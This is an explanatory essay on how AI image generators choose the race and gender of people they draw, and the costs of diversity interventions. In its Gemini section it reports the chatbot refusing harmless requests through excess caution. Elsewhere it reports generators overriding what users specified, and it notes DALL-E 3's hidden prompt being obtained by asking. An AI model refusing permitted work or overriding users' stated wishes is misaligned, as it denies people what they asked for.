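A fair default also depends on which country's population it reflects. Jung and colleagues list possible data sources that cover different populations, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Eurostat, the International Labour Organization's database and the World Bank. Nizam and Davis allow a US or a global target and used global figures by default where they existed. A global figure avoids treating the United States as the norm, but it may not match any actual hospital or office. The user's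 own country seems a better guess when a request names no place. However, the system may not know that country, and the prompt's language is a poor guide to it, since a request in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles.

Sometimes the prompt itself determines the right mix of people. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, which was a men's tournament. A measure that compared those images with the world's population, or with an even split, would penalise a system for correctly showing men, so the researchers let the reference distribution depend on the prompt.

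Then there is the choice of year, and of whether to count everyone in a job or only those entering it. Suppose that careers in a profession last 40 years and the same number of people join each year. Women were 20% of new entrants until ten years ago and have been 50% since. The workforce is now

(10 × 50% + 30 × 20%) / 40 = 27.5% women

so the proportional target is 27.5% if the reference population is everyone in the profession and 50% if it is the new entrants. The first figure suits a news story about the profession as it is. The second suits a careers brochure, whose readers will train and work mainly with the newer group. Neither suits a picture of a very senior member, because everyone with more than ten years' experience belongs to cohorts that were 20% female. Part of the dispute between the proportional and equal-shares standards is therefore a dispute about dates.

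Many requests have no matching labour statistics. For these, Nizam and Davis fall back on equal shares (16.7% each) of the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification. One of their examples is "a smiling person". But almost everyone smiles, so the general population of wherever the picture is set is a fairly good reference population for that request. A developer who falls back on equal shares is switching to another standard and should say so.

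Relevant figures do exist for "a person suspected of a crime", but Nizam and Davis reject US arrest records as a target because the records reflect policing patterns and other systemic factors. Their conclusion is sensible, but their reason would also rule out the occupational statistics they are willing to use, since the share of women among CEOs reflects systemic factors too. A better reason is that a picture of a suspect attaches a stigma to the group it shows, while a picture of a CEO does not. If so, an accurate number isn't enough to make a target fair, because fairness also depends on what the picture implies about people.

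### Harm that no single picture does

All of these standards apply to sets of pictures, since there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a male CEO. In the chapter *Generative Discrimination* (2024), Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and two colleagues, all scholars of law and ethics, argue that discrimination can still arise across many such pictures.

They divide discriminatory output into two categories. Demeaning and abusive content, such as insults and hate speech, can do harm in a single output. Inadequate representation appears only across many outputs, produced together or over time. If a system keeps showing white men when users ask for people in important jobs, each picture may be unobjectionable, but the set leaves out most of the population. They conclude that the law should require testing and auditing. They also conclude that the companies that build these systems and those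 that deploy them should be jointly and severally liable for discriminatory output, so a claimant could recover the full amount from either.

The argument has a parallel in employment, where a firm can have a plausible explanation for each man it promotes and still have a pattern that needs explaining. The parallel is imperfect because a woman who was passed over has lost a promotion, whereas it is hard to say who lost what when 10,000 users each received one picture of a male CEO. Hacker and colleagues, who focus on European Union law, accept that existing legal categories such as direct and indirect discrimination don't always fit this kind of harm, and propose updating the law.

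They also leave p* open. They write that appropriate representation could follow an empirical measure, such as the current distribution of men and women in well-regarded jobs, or a normative one, such as equal representation. Their argument therefore gives a regulator a reason to measure p, but not a value to aim for. Their policy options include a "corridor of permissible output", and a range might be easier to agree on than a single value. For instance, a corridor from 10% to 50% women for CEOs would rule out the all-male set and let developers choose any share within that range.

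### What the pictures do to the people who see them

Whether under-representation across many pictures does harm is partly an empirical question. AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on it, recording their plans before they collected the data. Participants, who were US residents with English as their first language, each looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about the people in them, such as their apparent age and race, and then estimated a percentage.

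| Final question | Stereotyped set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of US chefs (or dietitians, or journalists) are white? | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| What percentage of US accountants (or mathematicians, or tailors) are men? | Six men | Three men and three women |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? | Six men with beards | Men with varying amounts of facial hair |
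| What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear headcovers? | Six women with covered heads | Three with covered heads and three without |

The sets differed in the trait under study but matched on others. In the experiment on race, for example, both sets had three men and three women. The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, so each experiment had four conditions. They calculated that a sample of 135 would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) 80% of the time. For each question, they also recruited 135 people who answered without seeing any pictures.

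In all four experiments, people who saw the varied set gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures. The stereotyped set raised estimates in three of the experiments. In the other, which asked about race, the difference was not significant. Whether participants believed the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but that is true only if those estimates were closer to the facts. If 80% of the people in a profession were white, a set with one white person in six would move viewers' estimates away from the truth. The experiments do show that viewers treat generated pictures as evidence about real shares. This is a problem for defending equal shares on the grounds that generic pictures make no statistical claim, and it is equally a problem for typical depiction.

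The experiments can't be used to choose between the proportional and equal-shares standards, because no group saw a set that matched the real workforce. Participants also gave their estimates within minutes, just after describing the people in each picture, so some may have reported the mix they had just seen without changing what they believed. And they saw only six pictures on one occasion, which is little evidence about the effect of seeing thousands over several years. The effect could accumulate or fade, or meeting real accountants could outweigh it.

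Some evidence suggests that such effects last for days. Neuroscience News reported an earlier experiment by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues in which people who had looked at gender-biased online images still showed stronger bias three days later than people who had read gender-biased text. This comparison with text doesn't measure how much bias the images added.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, is the best test of the corrective standard. It reports three studies with 1,881 US participants in all. Participants used what they thought was a prototype image generator and saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs. In different conditions, the pictures followed the gender stereotype for the job, showed equal numbers of men and women, or reversed the stereotype completely. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and DVDs. Everyone then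 took a timed sorting test that measured how much more strongly they associated brilliance with men than with women.

In the first study, stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen this association and evenly split pictures didn't weaken it. Reversed pictures did weaken it, with an average score of 0.10 against 0.20 in the objects group. In the second study, the reversed group scored 0.11 and the objects group 0.15. That difference was not significant, but the reversed group scored just significantly lower than people who had used no generator (0.18). In the third study, the reversed group scored slightly higher than the objects group (0.17 against 0.14), but again not significantly. A simple average of the three comparisons with the objects group gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect of the reversed pictures could be small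 or zero.

These results are compatible with AlDahoul and colleagues', because an estimate of how many accountants are men is a belief about a number, which six pictures can easily shift, while an automatic association between men and brilliance forms over a lifetime. But they leave the corrective standard weakly supported. Its best argument is that unusual pictures change how people think about who belongs in a job, and so far the evidence for this is one clear result that later studies did not firmly replicate.

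Pictures can also have an effect through the people who choose and publish them. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which covers five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, reports that people made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available AI pictures were stereotyped. Part of this is unavoidable, since people can only choose from the pictures available. But it means a generator's default affects which pictures reach a website or a textbook, and so what people who never used the generator see.

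## How do developers add diversity, and why has it produced wrong pictures?

A developer who wants a different default can change the words that reach the image model, the pictures it learns from, or the calculation that produces each image. Changing the words takes the least work because it needs no new training.

### Writing diversity into the prompt

OpenAI has tried to vary the people in its pictures since DALL-E 2. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it announced a technique that applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. The technique aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. This differs from matching the world's firefighters, because about half of all people are women and far fewer than half of firefighters are. OpenAI reported that users became 12 times more likely to say the images included people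 of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a rise from 2% to 24% and one from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold.

OpenAI added diversity to DALL-E 3's pictures by having ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts under a hidden instruction. If ChatGPT judged that a prompt didn't specify what the people should look like, it added traits such as race and gender to a longer description, which DALL-E 3 then drew. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in early testers' pictures were mostly white, young and female before the company tuned this process. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes an instruction to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way", especially for subjects with traditional biases, such as jobs. Anyone could get the text by asking for it, and different accounts received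 the same text, which suggests that it was genuine.

OpenAI scored several versions of the process on how well the rewritten prompts matched what it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instruction raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4 and 77.1 with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. OpenAI initially launched the version that scored 64.0 rather than a stronger one, citing trade-offs with speed, performance and user experience.

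The correction also depended on small differences in wording that few users would expect to matter. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt included the words "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some range of skin tones. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt included nothing about diversity, and the pictures showed little of it.

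Sometimes the rewriter added people the user had not asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, the original prompt described a palace built of golden potatoes, home to tiny potato kings. The rewritten prompt placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

Added traits can also spread beyond the person they describe. OpenAI tested a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar, and specified only the man's ethnicity. Describing him as "Asian" made the woman look Asian too, but describing him as "African" did not make her look African. In another test, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park also changed the park behind him.

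### Instructions that add bias or overshoot

Hidden instructions can introduce demographic assumptions even when they aren't meant to affect diversity. To study the effect of system prompts, Park and colleagues compared four generators that use a large language model to interpret the request with four that don't. Each generator made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, which had four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to long descriptions. The generators with a language model were more demographically skewed at every level. A language model also wrote the longest prompts from neutral job titles, and it added words such as "his", "woman" and "late 40s" without being asked.

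The eight generators differ in much besides their system prompts, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Removing the system prompt is a better test, and it reduced the skew only slightly. On a scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (the greatest skew), the average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5. Park and colleagues describe the influence of system prompts as strong, which is fair for the gendered words in the decoded text, but most of the skew in the pictures evidently comes from somewhere else.

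A developer might try to fix the skew by putting a fairness instruction in the system prompt. Park and colleagues tested this on prompts that gave only a job title, and scored the results so that a lower score means a more even mix.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
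| FairPro, a new instruction for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more skewed than the default did. FairPro, the researchers' own method, worked better. It has the generator's language model read the user's prompt, identify stereotypes the picture might repeat, and write a system prompt for that request alone. This system prompt preserves whatever the user specified, so "a female data engineer" stays female while her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro adds about 5% to Qwen-Image's generation time and 23% to SANA1.5's. Its scores are still far from those of an even mix, and SANA1.5's pictures matched their prompts a little less closely than without FairPro.

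Other generators respond too strongly to diversity instructions. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five generators for pictures of five jobs, using a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a version with explicit diversity instructions. They made ten pictures for each combination. The table gives the percentage of women for two of the generators.

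| Job | Grok-2, neutral | Grok-2, diversity | Imagen 4, neutral | Imagen 4, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Software engineer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Athlete | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grok-2's pictures of CEOs went from showing only men to showing only women. Ten pictures are too few to establish the exact shares, but the change is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller changes in the study could easily be chance, such as the drop in the share of women among FLUX.1-dev's CEOs from 56% to 33%.

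The instructions did not move every job towards balance. Grok-2 added women to all three jobs where it had drawn none, but it added no men among nurses or teachers. Imagen 4 did add men among nurses, but women then made up only 40% of its nurses, compared with about 90% of nurses in the US. The share of White people among Grok-2's software engineers fell from 90% to zero, although these percentages leave out anyone whom the annotators placed outside the Asian, Black and White categories.

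One likely reason for the overshoot is that the generator makes each picture separately. A picture of one person can't be diverse, so the obvious way to follow the instruction is to show someone who departs from the stereotype. If the generator does this for ten pictures of a CEO, all ten show women. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software choose "a woman" or "a man" at random before the rewriting step, with odds that follow the chosen standard, and then add the choice to the prompt. The share of women would then match the odds on average, provided the generator followed the prompt.

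### Changing what the model learns

Developers can change a model's defaults through training, without adding words to the prompt. Before training DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow filters for particular kinds of material. The sexual images that the broad filters caught disproportionately showed women, possibly in part because the filters themselves were biased. Loosening them therefore kept more pictures of women in the training data.

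Developers can also adjust a model after its main training by training it further on chosen examples. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a plan to include more diverse examples at this stage for GPT-4o's image generator, which followed DALL-E 3. This method doesn't require adding people to the prompt, which can put them where they don't belong, such as a Filipino man in a kingdom of potatoes. But it teaches the model one default for everybody, which is slower to correct than an instruction, and nobody can find the cause of a wrong picture by reading a rewritten prompt.

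OpenAI compared the two generators on underspecified prompts such as "a doctor", making 20 pictures for each prompt. These are its results for pictures of one person.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 14% | 21% |
| Share of white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

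GPT-4o was more varied on all of these measures, but 54% of the prompts still produced the same gender in all 20 pictures. The measure is also lenient, because one woman among 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as varied. A generator that drew women only 10% of the time would count as varied on 88% of its prompts.

The 14% for DALL-E 3 is surprising because the people in its early testers' pictures were mostly female. Both findings can be correct, since the testers chose their own subjects while the later comparison used a fixed set of prompts. The difference shows how much a generator's apparent bias depends on what people ask for.

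OpenAI also measured how even the mix was with Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of women. H is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. OpenAI wrote that its data did not imply a single correct balance and that it did not expect to reach either extreme. But it also planned to raise this score, and raising it means moving towards equal shares. A model that matched the US workforce by making 90% of its nurses women would score only 0.47. OpenAI's eventual goal was to fit pictures to each user's location, which would require a measure with a different target for each place.

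OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) concentrate on sexual, violent and otherwise prohibited images. Neither includes a measure of who appears in the pictures. OpenAI may measure representation internally, but outsiders have to rely on independent audits, such as Entezami and colleagues' audit of GPT Image 2.

### Steering each person separately

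Steering changes the numbers inside the model while it generates an image, without changing the user's prompt or the trained model. A simple version, Embedding Arithmetic, takes the embeddings (numerical representations) of paired prompts such as "a photo of a Black carpenter" and "a photo of a carpenter". It subtracts the second embedding from the first and averages the differences over several jobs, which gives a direction that represents "Black" more or less independently of the job. Adding this direction to the embedding of a new prompt makes a Black person more likely to appear.

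But the shift applies to the whole scene, so if a user asks for four nurses, it pushes all four towards the same race and gender. A thousand such pictures could have a good overall mix even if each one showed four people who looked alike.

In October 2026, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, presented a way to steer each person separately. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, the model draws normally until step 4 of 21. By then its self-attention layers contain rough outlines of the people, and a small additional network uses them to mark where each person is. The software assigns each person one of eight combinations of race and gender at random. For the next six steps, the model calculates its ordinary update to the picture and one extra update per person, then combines them:

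v′ = v + λ × Σ Mᵢ(vᵢ − v)

v is the ordinary update, and vᵢ is the update that would push the whole scene towards the traits assigned to person i. Mᵢ is a mask that keeps the change within that person's outline, and λ sets the strength of the change. The model then finishes the picture without further steering.

The researchers tested the method on 30 occupations, with two to four people per picture, and made 4,500 pictures with each method. These results are for FLUX.1-dev.

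| Measure | No steering | Embedding Arithmetic | Separate steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within each picture (1 is highest) | 0.524 | 0.285 | 0.794 |
| Racial imbalance over all pictures (0 is even) | 0.748 | 0.079 | 0.299 |
| Gender imbalance over all pictures (0 is even) | 0.608 | 0.434 | 0.504 |

Embedding Arithmetic nearly removed the overall racial imbalance but made each picture more uniform than it had been without steering. Separate steering greatly increased the variety within pictures but had only a small effect on gender. For two genders, the imbalance scores correspond to a drop in the majority gender's share from 80% of the people to 75%, and from 68% to 62% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

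In a test with 65 completed sessions, raters judged the separately steered picture more diverse than the unsteered one 88.5% of the time, but preferred it overall only 47.4% of the time, which is about even. Separate steering also takes longer, increasing the time to produce a picture of three people from 7.8 to 14.6 seconds.

The method does not check what the user wanted. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that it would change people's demographics even if a user requested "four male doctors", and they suggest adding a component that detects such constraints.

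### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known case of unwanted diversity involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to make pictures of people, using an image model called Imagen 2. Users then showed that it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. It also refused some harmless requests.

Google paused Gemini's pictures of people. On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Because Gemini's users come from all over the world, Google had tuned it to show a range of people when someone asked, for example, for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended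 and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get just that, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to make pictures of any group. Baum and Villasenor report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

Some people saw the episode as bias against white people. If a generator that never draws a female CEO is biased whatever its developers intended, then so is one that replaces white people in scenes where they belong. Refusing to draw a white person on request would be worse, because the user has said what the picture should show. Raghavan's explanation addresses only part of this complaint. Excessive caution can explain why Gemini refused harmless requests, but he gave no figures on whether it refused requests for white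 people more often than others.

Others saw a clumsy attempt to correct a real skew. Audits had found that generators drew mostly white people by default, so Google had a good reason to intervene. A diversity rule without exceptions would produce the kind of soldiers that users saw. Meta's image generator made the same mistake and drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers of the United States. The pictures of soldiers also did little for the people Google wanted to include, since they put German uniforms on members of groups that the Nazis persecuted.

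These views are compatible, because a well-meant rule can have biased results. The missing exception explains the soldiers well, but it doesn't settle whether Gemini treated white people worse in general. Someone could have tested that by requesting matched scenes from, say, European and African history and comparing both the pictures and the refusals.

About six months later, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that over the following days it would start letting Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Axios reported the change on 28 August in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Users of Gemini Advanced and the business versions got early access, starting in English. Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI’s Image Generation Of People* quotes Google as saying it would still exclude photorealistic pictures of identifiable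 people and any depictions of minors.

Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, attempts to provoke failures, and clear product principles, but these don't explain how the new version decided when to show a range of people. Balestri's later audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image suggests that the push for racial variety did not last, at least for neutral prompts, where a classifier labelled almost everyone white.

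### How much accuracy do diversity instructions cost?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diversity instructions cause historical errors. The researchers tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. They could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

To build their benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4o list historical events from different periods and cultures, with three kinds of participant for each event. They searched Wikipedia for evidence about the participants, and GPT-4o used this evidence to label which racial or gender groups took part and which was the most common. The benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

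The researchers then asked each generator for a picture showing the faces of representative participants. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. To see how the main measures work, suppose everyone in the real group was white, and the picture shows mostly white people plus one Black and one East Asian person.

- **Most common group.** The picture is right that white people were the most common, so it scores 100%.
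- **Groups present.** The picture is right that white people took part and that four other groups did not, but wrong about two groups. It scores 5/7, or 71%.
- **Diversity divergence.** The picture shows three groups instead of one, so it scores (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

A fourth measure, an F1 score, also compares the groups present and fell whenever the second measure did.

Wan and colleagues tested two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other said that anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour or race. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race. The last column expresses the divergence as the average number of surplus groups per picture.

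| Instruction | Most common group | Groups present | Surplus groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from a language model | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of" race | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from a language model | 77.1% | 60.9% | 1.8 |
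| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions reduced accuracy. The drop of about five points in the second column is more serious than it looks, because a picture with the wrong most common group is still right about five of the seven groups and scores 71%. A five-point drop is therefore roughly equivalent to 18 in every 100 pictures changing from the right group to a wrong one. The figure is approximate because an entry can have more than one most common group.

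DALL-E 3 made many errors even without a diversity instruction, so the instruction did not cause all of them. Some of the 1.3 surplus groups are probably the classifier's mistakes, because one misclassified face can add a group.

The paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence, exaggerates the effect because it averages increases of 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting value was small. One of DALL-E 3's gender results also matches Stable Diffusion's in every digit, which looks like a copying error, so the results for race are a safer guide.

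The instructions made the pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. Where diversity rose and accuracy did not fall, the real participants may have been a more mixed group than the pictures made without the instructions had shown.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to add facts about who took part to the image prompt, along with the diversity instruction. In one version, a language model supplies these facts itself. In the other, the system searches Wikipedia and a language model summarises the results. The Wikipedia version made the images more accurate on race than they were without any diversity instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable, because it could conclude that only men had taken part and still plan to add women.

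However, the Wikipedia version had an advantage in this test because it searched for facts the same way the researchers had when they made the answer key. It was therefore likely to find the same passages and repeat any mistakes in them. The test was fairer for the version that relied on a language model's own knowledge, and that version's smaller gains are probably closer to what a developer could expect.

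### The order of the checks

These failures suggest that a system should decide each trait of each person by following the user's words first, then any facts that the context implies, and should use its default only when neither settles the trait. Steering that changes "four male doctors" ignores the user's words, and the rule that produced diverse German soldiers ignores the context. Grok-2's all-female CEOs show a problem with the default itself, which the first two steps would not catch.

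The user's request should take priority over historical accuracy because people sometimes want a picture that departs from history. A theatre company staging a play with a Black George Washington needs a poster that shows him that way. OpenAI adopted this rule for GPT-4o, which should follow the attributes a user specifies even if the result is historically inaccurate. When the user specifies none, the picture should fit the history. OpenAI tested such cases with prompts like "the founding fathers", and GPT-4o showed the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. The test covered only demographically uniform groups, which are the easiest to get right.

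For mixed groups, the facts narrow the choice but don't settle it. If a ship's crew included European and South Asian sailors, the system should show people from those groups, in roughly their real shares if it can find those figures. It also has to allow for errors in its sources. About 7% of the checked labels in Wan and colleagues' benchmark were wrong, even though GPT-4o had Wikipedia passages to work from. A system that treated every finding as certain would sometimes omit a minority that was present, so it should leave the trait open when the evidence is weak or conflicting.

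The checks have to apply to one trait at a time. In the request "a female doctor treating German soldiers in 1943", the user specifies the doctor's gender, and the context gives a good deal of information about the soldiers' gender, race and age. The doctor's age is still open, so the system uses its default. A system that made a single choice about whether to diversify the whole scene would get some of these traits wrong.

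None of the methods described here makes all three checks. FairPro keeps what the user specified and varies the rest, but it has no separate step for looking up facts. Wan and colleagues' method looks up facts, but they tested it on prompts that left race and gender open, so their results don't show whether it would follow a request for something unhistorical. A developer could combine the two, which would add a search and some extra processing for each picture. For a present-day office worker or police officer, though, the search would usually find no fact that settles who should appear, so the default would apply.

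## When is more diversity unwelcome in pictures of workplaces, police and suspects?

No historical record determines who should appear in a picture of a present-day office or police stop, so a varied cast can't be wrong in the way that Gemini's German soldiers were. It can still mislead or harm people, for four reasons:

- Viewers may take the picture as a claim about a real organisation, such as the police force whose recruitment page it illustrates.
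- People may use it as evidence, as they do with a portrait of a suspect.
- The role may carry a stigma, as "thief" and "drug dealer" do.
- The picture may be about the relation between two people, as in a police stop, so that changing either person changes what viewers think it is about.

None of these applies to an office worker on a slide about spreadsheets, and varying such people costs very little.

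### Pictures of a real organisation

If a software company with three men for every woman puts a generated picture of an evenly mixed team on its careers page, applicants may reasonably believe the office looks like that. The same picture could illustrate a textbook chapter on teamwork without implying anything about a real company's staff.

*Counterfeit diversity* (Kroeper, Williams and Murphy, 2022) reports four experiments on recruitment pictures that exaggerate the number of women. *Report #2* (Harris, 2022) describes and repeats the third. Participants saw an imaginary firm's website, with pictures showing either equal numbers of men and women or three men for every woman. They then imagined their first day at work and learned the real ratio. They rated how sincerely the firm wanted more gender diversity, how much they would worry about being stereotyped or left out, and how much the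 job interested them.

Kroeper and colleagues found that both women and men considered the firm that exaggerated its diversity insincere. This reduced their interest in the firm and made women worry more about how it would treat them. When Harris repeated the experiment with 523 US adults, 13 of the 17 main findings held up, but a further analysis did not reproduce the result most relevant here. The original experiment found that misleading and honest pictures of a mostly male firm had different effects on women's worries by changing how sincere the firm seemed. The replication found no significant difference between these effects. Much of the worry may therefore have come from the office being mostly male.

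It is also unclear whether such pictures attract applicants. In a field study by researchers from three universities and the consulting firm Irrational Labs, diverse pictures of employees produced no observable change in the number or quality of minority applicants (Fortune, 2023). Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people find an organisation more appealing when its staff resemble them. The results may differ, Fortune notes, because the researchers put all non-white employees into one category, which could have hidden people's responses to seeing their own group. Exaggerating diversity can also put off the people it is meant to attract. In Australian research reported by KQED, students of Asian ethnicity liked a university advertisement with many Asian faces less than one with a realistic number.

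An image generator usually doesn't know who works at a particular organisation, so its default will fit some organisations much better than others. College brochures have a similar problem. The sociologist Timothy Pippert and his colleagues compared more than 10,000 brochure photographs with the real student bodies of US colleges, and press reports said that whiter colleges showed more diversity. The statistician Lumley (2013) pointed out in *Diversification* that the share of Black students in the photographs was about 15% whatever the college's real share. Whiter colleges' brochures exaggerated more because those colleges had fewer Black students. Similarly, a generator that made 15% of all office workers Black would be accurate for a firm whose staff were 15% Black, but would show three times the real share for a firm where it was 5%.

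Pictures that make a police force look more diverse than it is can also hide a problem that the public would want to fix. Peyton, Weiss and Vaughn (2022), in *Beliefs about minority representation in policing and support for diversification*, surveyed 2,017 US adults and 644 residents of Yonkers, New York. The national sample overestimated the share of women among US police officers by an average of 22 percentage points and the share of non-white officers by 14 points. When the researchers gave people the real figures, support for hiring officers from under-represented groups rose, but trust in the police, measured only in Yonkers, fell. The researchers did not test pictures, but AlDahoul and colleagues found in their experiments that even six generated pictures can shift such estimates. A police website full of invented, diverse officers could therefore lead people to overestimate diversity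 even more.

Pictures that match the real staff may still make a workplace seem more diverse than it is. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* describes an experiment in which people looked at a set of faces that was 95% white and estimated that it was 83% white. Their support for a diversity programme was also slightly lower than that of people who received a description instead (71.1 against 74.5). The University at Buffalo's *Successful minority employees can create a false sense of diversity* (2026) summarises research finding that prominent women and minority employees can also make an organisation seem more diverse than it is.

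Sometimes the problem is that the person in the picture is invented, and changing their gender or race would not fix that. PetaPixel's *Icelandic Police Vow to Stop Using AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) describes a police force that posted a generated picture of a smiling officer helping a child with a helmet, then promised to stop using such images.

Removing signs of diversity can mislead people too. In March 2026, an independent ethics committee considered a photograph of officers at Leeds Pride from which West Yorkshire Police's communications team had removed the rainbow epaulettes. Members called the change a misrepresentation, according to the force's *Digital alteration of images* (2026). They wanted the force to declare any approved alterations and take extra care with those that affect a protected characteristic, such as race or sexual orientation. The committee was discussing edited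 photographs, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI-generated officers whom a force presents as its own.

### Pictures that people use to find a suspect

A portrait of a suspect has to match one particular person, so no standard for a fair mix applies to it. A witness may remember a moustache and a hooded top but not the shape of the man's nose. A pencil sketch can leave the nose vague, but a photo-like picture can't, so the generator has to invent it. If the witness did not see the suspect's skin tone clearly, deliberately varying it would be as much an invention as using the generator's default.

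The idea of using AI to make police sketches is almost as old as the popular image generators. *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* (Xiang, 2023) describes a program that two developers built with DALL-E 2 at a hackathon in December 2022 to save the two to three hours a sketch usually takes. The program had no users at the time.

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, began releasing AI-generated pictures of suspects in 2025. The first, in April, showed a man suspected of grabbing a student, and the second, in November, followed a shooting. According to Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*, the department's artist, Mike Bonasera, still interviews the witness and draws a sketch by hand, then uses ChatGPT to make it look like a photograph. The picture is labeled as not showing a real person. Bryan Schwartz, a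 law professor quoted in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025), knew of no other US department that did this.

The department has a reasonable defence. Bonasera told McFarland (2025) that a picture becomes the official sketch only once the witness recognises the person in it, and that the first picture had brought in a few leads. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* reports that police say they use the pictures to investigate, not as grounds for an arrest. But neither picture had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times asked.

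The witness's approval is also a weak safeguard, because a clear face can influence a vague memory. Nicole Napolitano of the Center for Policing Equity warned of this in Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), two years before Goodyear's first picture. The public may also be overconfident in a realistic picture. "One good thing about a sketch is it's sketchy," the law professor Brandon Garrett told Phoenix New Times. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worried less about pictures that are obviously wrong than about those with six subtle differences. Even a generator with an 80% chance of getting each of six missing features right would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), assuming the guesses are independent.

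The generator may take missing features from a default face. Goodyear's first picture closely resembled an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera himself, which the department had posted a day earlier. The resemblance could be a coincidence, but a default face for white men with brown moustaches would also explain it.

Sharpening a real photograph carries the same risk, because the software adds made-up details where the camera didn't capture any. After the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people tried to improve pictures of the suspect with AI, and OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025) lists the results as an AI incident. A year later, a sheriff's office in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered image that it had posted to identify people connected to a break-in. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*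 (Weston, 2026) reports that the sheriff then ended the use of AI to enhance suspects' photos.

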